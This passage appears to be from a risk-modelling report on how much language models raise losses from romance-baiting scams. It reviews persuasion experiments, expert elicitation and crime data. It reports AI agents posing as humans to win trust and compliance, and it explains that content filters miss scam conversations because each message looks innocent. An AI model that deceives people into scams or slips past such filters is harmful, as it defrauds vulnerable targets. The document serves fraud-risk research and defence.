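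The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better conversation from the effect of more conversation. This matters a great deal for an estimate of assistance but hardly at all for one of substitution. Software could give scam targets the same attention, while a worker with 20 open conversations couldn't.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Guessing would have been right only about half the time, so the AI must have differed from the person in ways the volunteers could recognise once they had a reason to look, even though the researchers attribute the result to hindsight. A public that expects AI in such conversations might therefore trust it less than these volunteers did.

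### How the design may have affected the result

The ratio of AI to human compliance in the experiment is about 2.5. The table shows how the experiment's main features could make that ratio too high or too low for a real scam compound.

| Feature | Likely effect on the ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The human partners had six hours of training and were not criminals | Too high | Scam workers have more practice, and coercion gives them a strong motive |
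| The partners recommended different apps under different pretexts | Unknown | A productivity app may appeal to more people than a puzzle game |
| Ten people withdrew | Unknown | They may have responded differently to the two partners |
| No money was at stake | Unknown, but both rates are too high | Installing an app costs almost nothing |
| The models date from 2024 and early 2025 | Too low | Newer models may converse better, if they cooperate |
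| The same partner built trust and made the request | Too high | Trust in the AI may not carry over to a closer |
| Partners introduced themselves as part of the study team | Unknown, but both rates are probably too high | The request may have looked like part of the study |
| Volunteers had to keep talking | Unknown | Real targets can stop replying at any time |

The choice of human partners could account for much of the gap. If experienced scam workers had persuaded eight volunteers instead of four, the ratio would have been 1.25. The researchers expect that their human partners did worse than a real syndicate's workers would.

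The difference between the requests could also matter. The agent had been mentioning its work on the productivity app since the fifth day, so participants already knew about the app when the request came. How a low-stakes choice is set up can greatly change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across five experimental conditions, compared with 20% expected by chance. Researchers who repeat the seven-day experiment could solve this problem by randomly assigning the two apps and pretexts to the partners.

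The ten withdrawals are a limited concern because each one removed an answer about both partners. If none of the ten would have installed either app, the rates fall to 31% and 13%, but the ratio stays at 2.5. The ratio could be as low as 0.7 if all ten would have complied only with the person, or as high as 5 if all ten would have complied only with the AI. The researchers say people left for lack of time or interest, which makes either extreme unlikely.

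### Larger studies of closeness and persuasion

A larger blinded experiment found a smaller advantage for AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students spend 15 minutes taking turns with a partner answering questions about themselves. The researchers had prepared all the partner's answers in advance, using either real people or PaLM 2, an older Google model. When the questions were emotional and the students believed the partner was human, they rated their closeness to the AI at 4.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.85 for people. With small talk, people scored higher than the AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

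The AI's answers couldn't be adapted to what the students wrote, so the study may understate what AI can do in a real conversation. The researchers also tried to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the students gave the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the partners. A fraud study that used a very easy request would have the same problem.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also used real money. In its experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation and received a £1 bonus, then were asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

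When the researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, they are comparing two increases in average giving, so an analyst can't multiply a pass rate by that figure. If people in the comparison group gave 40 pence on average (an invented figure), the averages would be 61.3 pence with AI and 46.6 pence with canvassers, a ratio of only 1.3. The result closest to a pass rate is the share of people who gave anything, which was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers. Donors also gave about 13 pence more each when they had talked to the AI. In a fraud model, that increase would belong in the average loss per victim.

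AI's advantage in persuasion may depend on a speed that it couldn't use while posing as a human. In experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it (a difference of 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6). An AI posing as a romantic partner has to write short messages at a believable pace, so it would lose much of this advantage. The researchers did not repeat the speed test with donations. Even an AI that only equalled a skilled persuader could hold many more conversations, but that is an effect on capacity rather than on trust building or conversion.

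The donation study is good evidence that AI can persuade people to give money, but weak evidence about how much a fraud victim would pay. Participants gave a real charity up to £1 of money they had just received. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. That matters less for fraud, because the group stays in contact until the target pays.

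Trust ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on real petitions, in which AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across 15 experimental conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few conditions a moderate correlation is still possible (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5). Even so, an analyst should not convert the higher trust scores in the seven-day experiment into a higher pass rate.

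The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Scam groups also drop unreceptive targets before asking for anything, so AI could have a larger effect on the people who remain than on volunteers in general.

### Weak results from covert persuasion

A November 2026 field experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

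Part of the reason is that the covert arguments rarely came up. They appeared in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people meant to receive them never did. But adjusting for this only doubles the effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. People who received more of the arguments were no more persuaded than those who received fewer.

A scammer can bring up investing at any time, return to it every day and eventually ask for money, so the open conversation matches fraud more closely than the covert one. The covert result would be more relevant to a group that only dropped hints.

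Paid studies guarantee a conversation that might never happen otherwise. Gressel and colleagues required volunteers to chat for 15 minutes a day, so their result leaves out everyone who would have stopped replying. If AI doubled compliance among people who kept talking, but 40% fewer people kept talking to it, it would multiply overall compliance by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. AI might instead keep more people talking, since the volunteers chose to write far more to the AI than to the person.

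### Why another test found little help for fraudsters

Mai and colleagues graded models' answers to a would-be fraudster and concluded that the models gave limited help. The seven-day experiment suggests that AI can do much of a scam worker's job. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

| | Mai and colleagues | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | Supply plans, false identities and other criminal material | Hold a friendly conversation for a week |
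| Comparison | What experts thought a web search would provide | A trained person doing the same task |
| Outcome | A grade for the text | Trust, and compliance with a request |
| Most relevant to | A beginner without a playbook | A group with a playbook and many conversations to staff |

A message asking how someone's day went has almost no value as criminal material, so it would probably score a 2 at best on Mai and colleagues' actionability scale. Yet messages like this make up most of the work in romance-baiting. The seven-day agent also never had to produce a criminal plan, because the researchers wrote it.

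A model can refuse to design a scam and still do the work of carrying it out, because its safeguards have little to react to when each message looks innocent. The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tried also failed to recognise romance-baiting conversations. Mai and colleagues found that disguising the purpose of a request made less difference for romance scams than for identity theft. They attribute this to the blurred line between legitimate and harmful requests about social situations.

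An established group already has scripts that work, so for such a group the low grades support a ratio near 1 for AI's effect on script quality. They provide very little evidence about trust building. The grades matter more for a lone beginner, because someone without a plan may never start a conversation for the AI to continue.

An analyst who wants a pass rate has to observe how people respond rather than grade the conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed what people believed or did.

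### From volunteers to victims

Gressel and colleagues point out that the 46% compliance rate is not an estimate of how many targets would pay. They argue that AI could be more dangerous to real victims, who may be less familiar with technology than university volunteers. If so, human scammers would also succeed more often with those victims, which would leave AI less room to improve on their results. If workers already won the trust of 60% of a vulnerable group, AI could raise that rate by a factor of at most 1.67.

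Higher stakes could lower or raise the ratio. Someone who slightly prefers one partner might install an app for that partner only but refuse to invest their savings with either, in which case AI's advantage would disappear. Or large requests might depend more on a strong emotional bond, where the AI did best. These experiments can't settle this, because none asked people to risk a sum that would hurt them to lose.

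Seven days is shorter than the weeks or months most insiders described, but longer than the three or four days at Akshit's compound. Over a longer period, the agent would have had more chances to contradict itself. It forgot one volunteer's name within the week, although simple excuses repaired such mistakes.

Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on finance, health and public policy, and found significant differences between countries and between subjects. The seven-day experiment was entirely in English, so a stage map with separate rows for languages needs wider ranges for the other languages.

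### Turning the compliance ratio into a pass rate

The first step is to find the statistical uncertainty in the ratio of 2.5. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.2 to 5.3 if the four people who complied with the person also complied with the AI, and 0.8 to 8 if nobody complied with both. The next step is to decide how much of the advantage would carry over to a real group. One simple way is to use an exponent:

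$$p_{\text{AI}} = p_0 \times r^{d}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the operation's own pass rate without AI, *r* is the ratio from the experiment, and *d* is the share of the advantage, on a logarithmic scale, that carries over to the operation. The whole ratio applies if *d* is 1, and AI makes no difference if *d* is 0. The value of *d* is a judgement, and stating it lets other people dispute it.

The table applies this to the invented operation from the earlier worked example, in which 10% of 200 monthly conversations reach hand-off, half of the people the closers take on make a payment, and each person who pays loses $20,000. The first row uses the low end of the wider confidence interval because experienced workers may do better than AI.

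| Assumption | Ratio | Share reaching hand-off | Monthly loss if closers can take 25 cases | Monthly loss if closers can take 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does worse than experienced workers | 0.8 | 8% | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| No difference (*d* = 0) | 1.0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Half the advantage carries over (*d* = 0.5) | 1.6 | 16% | $250,000 | $320,000 |
| All of it carries over (*d* = 1) | 2.5 | 25% | $250,000 | $500,000 |

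The range for the pass rate is therefore 8% to 25%. The table leaves out ratios above 2.5 because the clearest biases (the inexperienced human partners and the missing hand-off) both make the experiment's ratio too high. Better models could justify a higher upper limit.

If the closers can handle only 25 cases, the loss is the same at any pass rate above 12.5%. A more precise estimate of the ratio would be useful only if it showed whether the true value was below 1.25. If the group could hire more closers, the upper part of the range would also matter.

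To avoid double counting, the analyst should apply the ratio only to trust building, not to conversion as well. Any increase in the number of conversations the group can hold needs a separate estimate, because the experiment did not compare the staff time each partner required.

These figures measure the effect of replacing people with AI, but the 300-person organisation uses AI to assist its workers, which probably affects the pass rate less. Hackenburg and colleagues let elite debaters practise against the AI for about eight hours and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' persuasiveness rose by only 1 percentage point, which could be chance. Live drafts may help more than coaching because workers can send good drafts as written and ignore bad ones. A ratio of 1.0 to 1.6 is a reasonable starting range for this organisation.

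### Testing the hand-off

All these estimates assume that targets prepared by AI are as likely to pay as targets prepared by people. If they aren't, AI could reduce the group's income while appearing to improve trust building. Suppose the closers in the example are at capacity, with 25 cases a month, but only 35% of the AI-prepared targets pay instead of 50%. The group would then average 8.75 payers and $175,000 a month, less than the $200,000 it took in without AI.

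Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning volunteers to a human or an AI partner for a week, then having the same team of trained people take over every conversation. The team would not know whether a human or an AI had talked to each volunteer first. They would receive the same kind of notes and make the same harmless request under the same pretext. Researchers should count everyone assigned, including those who stopped replying, and separately record which volunteers the team accepted, how many of those complied and how long each case took.

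The test also has to copy how the group hands over the target. In some compounds, a new worker takes over the same account and the target is not supposed to notice. In the "Date Bait" network, a second persona openly took over as a mentor. A hidden handover could fail if the closer writes differently from the AI. An open handover depends on whether the target trusts a newcomer whom a friend recommends.

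*Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) offers a useful method for the hidden version. The study repeatedly crossed two unrelated text conversations to test whether people noticed the incoherence. A fraud researcher could switch writers partway through a conversation and ask volunteers at the end whether anything seemed to change. Some volunteers should keep the same writer throughout, to show how often people report a change that never happened.

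Such a test would need many more people than the seven-day experiment. Detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 30% would take about 290 volunteers in each group, at the usual 0.05 significance threshold and 80% power, and more if each closer handles many volunteers. That comparison would be enough for a compound that always hands targets over. Testing whether the hand-off removes AI's advantage would require two more groups without a hand-off. Detecting the loss of a 10-point advantage would then take about 540 volunteers in each of the four groups.

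## Filling gaps with expert estimates and stating the uncertainty

Trials can supply some of the numbers in a fraud model, but not the share of targets who would hand over their savings or the number of cases a group's closers can handle. A trial also can't test an AI model that doesn't exist yet. In these cases, an analyst has to ask people with relevant experience for estimates, a method called *expert elicitation*. The nuclear industry has used it for decades, because serious accidents are too rare for past records to show how often they happen.

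*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and sorts evidence into experimental, historical and expert types. It describes the growing use of expert elicitation as partly a way to make up for weak tests, and warns that relying on it too heavily moves the uncertainty into personal judgement. Experts also struggle to give informed answers without data. An analyst should therefore look for trials and records first, and show the experts whatever turns up.

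### SaferAI's procedure

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's December 2025 cybercrime study, uses expert estimates to fill gaps and states the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues explain the method.

The researchers first listed types of attacker, target and attack, which could form hundreds of combinations. They kept nine scenarios that were realistic, mostly common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. For each one, they used incident reports and statistics to estimate a baseline without AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one person.

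Next, to link AI's abilities to the inputs of each model, the researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they asked what value an input would take if criminals had full access to an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. This lets the estimates cover future AI systems as well as current ones.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. For every value, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. An expert who answers "20, between 10 and 40, 80% sure" leaves a 20% chance that the true value is outside the range. With ten inputs and five tasks, each expert answered 50 such questions. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with a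 strong record of predicting events) and gave a second round of estimates on their own.

This took so much time that the researchers did it for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, they used five simulated experts, each an instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 given a description of a different cybersecurity career. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

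The researchers then turned each answer into a probability distribution. They used a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a PERT distribution, which has the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where *m* is the best guess, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values, chosen to fit the expert's range and confidence.

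Finally, they combined the inputs by Monte Carlo sampling, or repeated random draws. In each draw, a computer picks one expert at random, takes a value for every input from that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly damage. The results of many draws show how likely each level of damage is, according to the experts' estimates.

### Why each draw uses only one expert

An expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will probably give high values for every input, while a sceptic will give low ones. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, and one expert thinks AI doubles each of them while the other thinks it changes none.

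| Overall increase | Probability with one expert per draw | Probability with experts mixed within a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2× | 0% | 37.5% |
| 4× | 0% | 37.5% |
| 8× | 50% | 12.5% |
| Mean | 4.5× | 3.4× |

Mixing the experts' estimates makes 2× and 4× the most likely results, although neither expert expects either. It also lowers the mean and makes an eightfold increase look unlikely, even though half the panel expects it.

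Using one expert per draw solves only part of the problem, because the computer still draws that expert's inputs independently. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that writes more convincing messages probably also translates better. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related, and estimating all those relationships would add a lot of uncertainty.

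### What the estimates showed

The table gives the direction of the estimated change in yearly damage with the best AI of late 2025. The skill levels run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attacker's skill level | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Up, by the most |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Up |
| Stealing logins to sell | 2 | Up |
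| Flooding a website with traffic | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Down |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Up |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Up |
| Espionage | 5 | Down |

The researchers compared estimates from human and simulated experts for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a ransom, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

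However, a later study suggests that the wording of one question may explain part of this gap. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the simulated experts again gave low values for the ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that the average payment among those victims is $550,000. The question was about the average payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made clear that they meant only victims who pay, every first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

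A fraud analyst could easily cause the same confusion by asking, "How much does a target lose after reaching the closers?" If half of the targets who reach the closers pay, the answer could be $20,000, the average among those who pay, or $10,000, the average among all who reach them. If the model already includes the 50% pass rate, using $10,000 would count that rate twice and halve the estimated loss.

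Discussion can also make an estimate worse. Only one simulated expert on the Claude panel had read the ransom question correctly. It first estimated $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after learning that the others' estimates were much lower. The discussion leader should find out why an outlier disagrees before anyone revises.

The two simulated panels also disagreed widely about the number of attackers, and their stated reasons did not explain the difference. The baseline was 10 attackers. Assuming the most capable AI in the exercise, the median estimate was 30 among the human experts, 27 in the panel simulated by GPT-5.1 and 175 in the one simulated by Claude Opus 4.1. So simulated experts don't always underestimate quantities, and the choice of AI model can change an estimate more than sixfold.

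Agreement within a simulated panel is also poor evidence of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz found that after discussion, estimates from simulated experts running on the same AI model differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same expert description run on different AI models differed by 4.4 points. In a separate test on questions with known answers, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

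Human experts have similar problems. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed, two expert panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Some of SaferAI's nine experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, but others hardly did. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Simulated experts are cheap enough to use for drafting questions and finding ambiguities. But they have been least reliable at estimating quantities such as closing capacity, so a fraud analyst should get that estimate from people. Former team leaders and investigators who have worked on compound cases would be good choices. The analyst can check any panel by including a few questions with known answers, or by asking it to predict the result of a trial before the result is released.

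### Two faults in the results

The largest increase is in basic phishing, which also has the weakest link to its indicators. SaferAI's researchers found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or money), so they used the two hacking benchmarks for those steps. Cybench tests skills such as breaking codes and analysing software, and BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit and fix software flaws. Neither measures whether a stranger would believe an email. The simulated experts explained the increase by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails and research targets. Their estimates therefore seem to rest on general beliefs about AI, and a higher hacking score would be a poor reason to raise those estimates.

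A fraud model needs an indicator closer to the task than benchmark scores, such as the share of volunteers who comply with a harmless request. These results take longer to collect, but experts would have to extrapolate much less from them to a real scam.

The second fault concerns the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. The invented figures below for the number of attackers show how.

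| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 10 | 100 | 24.2 |
| With AI | 8 | 12 | 20 | 12.7 |

The best guess rises by 20%, but the mean falls by almost half, only because the estimate with AI leaves out the possibility of 100 attackers. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking experts how many times larger or smaller the value would be with AI, then multiplying every draw from the baseline by that ratio. Reporting the change in the best guess next to the change in the mean also helps, since opposite signs can reveal the error.

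Murray and colleagues say the method probably also underestimates total harm when rare events cause much of it, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how much individual cases vary. They recommend modelling extreme cases separately. This applies to romance-baiting if a few victims lose millions while most lose thousands.

SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. That is reasonable for comparisons the faults don't affect, but phishing's first place and the two apparent falls are among the study's least reliable results.

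### Low, central and high values for the scam example

The invented scam operation from the earlier sections has two important uncertain inputs. One is trust success with AI, the share of conversations that reach hand-off when workers use AI to draft messages. Without AI the share is 10%. The earlier estimate that assistance multiplies this by 1.0 to 1.6 gives a low value of 10%, a central value of 13% and a high value of 16%. The other uncertain input is closing capacity, which a panel might put at 20, 25 or 60 cases a month. The remaining inputs stay fixed: the operation has 200 conversations a month, closers get payment from half of the people they take on, and each payer loses $20,000. The baseline loss is $200,000 a month at all three capacities.

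| Trust success with AI | Closers can take 20 | Closers can take 25 | Closers can take 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 (1.0×) | $200,000 (1.0×) | $200,000 (1.0×) |
| 13% | $200,000 (1.0×) | $250,000 (1.25×) | $260,000 (1.3×) |
| 16% | $200,000 (1.0×) | $250,000 (1.25×) | $320,000 (1.6×) |

AI makes no difference in five of the nine cases, either because it doesn't improve trust building or because the closers have no spare capacity. The nine cases aren't equally likely. If the analyst gives each central value a probability of 50% and each low or high value 25%, and treats the two inputs as independent, the chance of no increase is 44% and the mean uplift is 1.17×. That is lower than the 1.25× in the central cell because one low input removes the whole effect, while a large effect requires both inputs to be high.

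*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the result changes when an input changes. If the analyst starts from the central cell and varies only trust success, the loss ranges from $200,000 to $250,000. Varying only closing capacity gives a range of $200,000 to $260,000. Neither range includes the $320,000 case, so calculating the full table is worthwhile when only a few inputs are uncertain.

The two inputs contribute almost equally to the uncertainty. With the probabilities above, learning the true closing capacity would remove, on average, about 40% of the variance in the loss, and learning the true trust success would remove about 36%. SaferAI had a similar result in its cybercrime models, where all four main factors contributed about equally, so sensitivity analysis doesn't always identify one input as the main source of uncertainty.

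The analyst can then choose between the studies by how much work each would take. A trial that could distinguish 10% from 13% would need at least 1,770 conversations in each group (at the usual 0.05 threshold and 80% power). A few interviews with former team leaders, or one set of seized tracking records, might be enough to estimate closing capacity, so the analyst should study that next. If capacity turned out to be 20, the analyst could skip the trial, because better trust building wouldn't increase losses unless the group found more closers. If it was 60, the trial would be much more valuable, since the extra loss could be anywhere from zero to $120,000 a month.

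Disagreement between experts can guide research in the same way. If one former team leader says 20 cases and another says 60, the analyst should first ask whether they are describing the same kind of group and counting the same thing. A short conversation may explain the difference without further research.

### A template for reporting the estimate

Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption, the evidence for it, and the analyst's confidence in it, so that others can see which assumptions new information has overturned. The template below records these for the invented operation, as if the analyst had collected the figures in the ways described.

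| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How much more would victims lose each month if workers used language models to draft messages, with the same staff? |
| Baseline and date | Translation software and written scripts, December 2026; victims lose $200,000 a month |
| Experimental inputs | Trust success with AI: 10% to 16%, from a small study of volunteers and adjusted by judgement (low confidence) |
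| Historical inputs | Contacts, replies, conversations and average loss, from the group's own records (medium confidence) |
| Expert inputs | Closing capacity: 20 to 60 cases a month, from interviews with former team leaders (low confidence) |
| Untested assumptions | AI brings in no extra replies; half of the people the closers take on pay, whether or not workers used AI |
| Range | $0 to $120,000 more a month (1.0× to 1.6×); mean 1.17×; 44% chance of no increase |
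| Most useful next study | Closing capacity |
| What would change the answer | The group hires closers; AI-prepared targets pay less often; a new model holds conversations without a worker |

The third row includes "adjusted by judgement" because the volunteer study tested AI as a replacement for a person, not as an assistant. Listing the result as purely experimental would hide that adjustment.

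The range covers uncertainty about two inputs, but the structure of the model could also be wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. A second version could let the group use its extra income to hire closers during the year, and a third could assume that AI-prepared targets pay less often. If closing capacity were the main limit in all three, the analyst could be fairly confident of that even if the dollar figures differed widely.

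## Checking the estimate against crime data

The estimate for the invented operation was that AI multiplies victims' losses by 1.0 to 1.6. It relies on a small experiment, interviews and judgement, so an analyst should check it against records of real crime. Almost any trend in fraud is easy to explain after seeing it, so the analyst should first write down what each record ought to show. The estimate assumed that AI drafts help workers win trust but bring in no extra replies, and that the closers' time limits the operation.

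| Record | Expected if the estimate is right | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Up by 0% to 60% at groups that adopt AI, relative to similar groups that don't | Policing or bank warnings that affect some groups more |
| Complaints | Up about as much as losses | A campaign that encourages reporting |
| Cases per worker | The same number of conversations, but more hand-offs | Workers pass on targets who aren't ready |
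| Languages | Little change | New recruits who speak other languages |
| Staffing | As many junior workers as before, and more hiring of closers | Raids, escapes or a move to another site |
| Prices of criminal services | Higher pay for closers and higher laundering fees | A greater risk of arrest |

An unexpected result in one row can show which assumption is wrong. For example, if a group starts working in five new languages, AI is probably bringing in replies that the estimate left out.

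National loss totals are too coarse to check the estimate. If every group adopted AI over three years and this raised losses 1.25-fold, AI would add about 8% a year. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose 26% in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. They grew faster between 2020 and 2024, by an average of 43% a year, based on figures in INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026). Losses in Singapore fell in 2025, although criminals there could use the same models. AI may still have added to Singapore's losses if better defences reduced them by more.

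Blockchain totals cover many countries, but they keep changing as companies identify more criminal accounts. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its figure for all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. For scams alone in 2025, Chainalysis had found at least $14 billion by January 2026 and expected the total to pass $17 billion, while TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) gives $35 billion. An effect of 25% is much smaller than these revisions and disagreements.

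Staffing records are no better for checking the estimate. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, links "at least 300,000 people" to the region with most of the known compounds. We can't tell from a minimum whether groups have cut a tenth of their workers.

A short interruption provides a more useful test. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) presents Chainalysis data in which payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped during the week of Chinese New Year since about 2022. The drop should shrink from year to year if software is taking over the conversations, and persist if AI only assists workers. But closers and launderers take holidays too, so a persistent drop would not prove that people still hold the conversations.

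### Where the 4.5-fold figure comes from

In March 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The announcement gives no source. The full threat assessment repeats the figure as an estimate and cites only a blog post by Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis to police forces and financial firms. Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, explained the comparison to a US Senate committee the day after the post appeared.

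Chainalysis divided scams into those with visible blockchain payments to Chinese AI vendors and those without. The vendors, many of which trade on Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

| Measure | Visible payments to AI vendors | No visible payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
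| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

These figures measure revenue, not profit, because they don't subtract what the groups spent. The post's wording may have changed, since PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that it originally also said "more profitable".

Chainalysis also compared different scams, rather than one operation with and without AI. The data therefore don't support the description in The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* of "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". Nor do they show better conversion, since nobody counted the people each scam contacted. Burns Koven suggests that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive. However, dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for scams linked to AI vendors and $133 for the others.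 This calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but it suggests more payments rather than larger ones.

**Selection.** Groups that buy AI tools may already be larger. In an invented example where AI has no effect, large groups take $5 million each and small ones take $500,000.

| | Large groups | Small groups | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI tools | 60 | 40 | $3.2 million |
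| Don't buy them | 45 | 855 | $725,000 |

The ratio is 4.4, almost the same as the published one, only because large groups buy the tools more often.

Burns Koven's testimony contains good evidence that something like this happened. It makes the same kind of comparison for other purchases and reports that, in dollar terms, scams using phishing kits are 688 times as effective as regular scams, and those using social media accounts bought in bulk are 238 times as effective. A ready-made kit is very unlikely to multiply a group's income by 688. Most of that gap must come from differences between the groups, and the same differences could produce a 4.5-fold gap.

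Wealth alone probably doesn't explain who buys AI tools. TRM Labs found a vendor selling a one-year deepfake package for about $3,000, which a scam that takes in $719,000 could afford. Larger groups may have more use for the tools. They also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one to an AI vendor.

The causation may be reversed, since a scam that is already doing well may buy AI to handle the extra work. CryptoSlate's *Crypto scammers net over $9B in 2024 as AI supercharges fraud* reports earlier Chainalysis data that suggest otherwise, because payments to AI vendors rose sharply a few days before major romance-baiting scams received money. But trust building usually takes weeks, so a tool bought days earlier can't have done most of it. The scammers may have bought the AI as part of an expansion they had already planned.

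**The definition of AI use.** Burns Koven says that many scams buy AI through ordinary payment channels. Chainalysis counts these as scams without AI, along with any group whose workers use only free chatbot accounts. Every insider Gressel and colleagues asked used ChatGPT, so many scams in the comparison group probably used AI too. If AI increases revenue, this misclassification would make the ratio too low. Selection makes it too high, and the size of each error is unknown, so 4.5 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on uplift and is unsuitable for the model. Chainalysis could learn more from the same data by following each scam before and after its first payment to an AI vendor.

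INTERPOL's repetition of the figure isn't independent confirmation either, because both organisations' figures come from the same comparison.

### What an adoption index measures

TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, published an index of criminals' AI use in August 2026. The overall score rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. It combines three components:

- prevalence, the share of known activity with a link to AI
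- breadth, the number of stages at which criminals use AI
- sophistication, from simple generated text to autonomous systems

The company uses expert judgement where it can't measure AI use directly, and its description of the method doesn't give the weights of the components.

A score of 54 does not mean that 54% of crimes involve AI, or that AI has increased crime by any particular amount. Breadth and sophistication can also rise because of better reporting. The index counts a capability in a given year only if a dated source shows it existed by then, so a group that used AI secretly in 2024 would not have raised that year's score.

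Ransomware shows why adoption and harm need separate measures. TRM Labs reports that the number of active ransomware groups rose 21% between 2024 and 2025, possibly because of AI, but total ransom payments were flat or slightly down. AI may have helped more groups enter ransomware without increasing its total revenue, or victims may have become less willing to pay.

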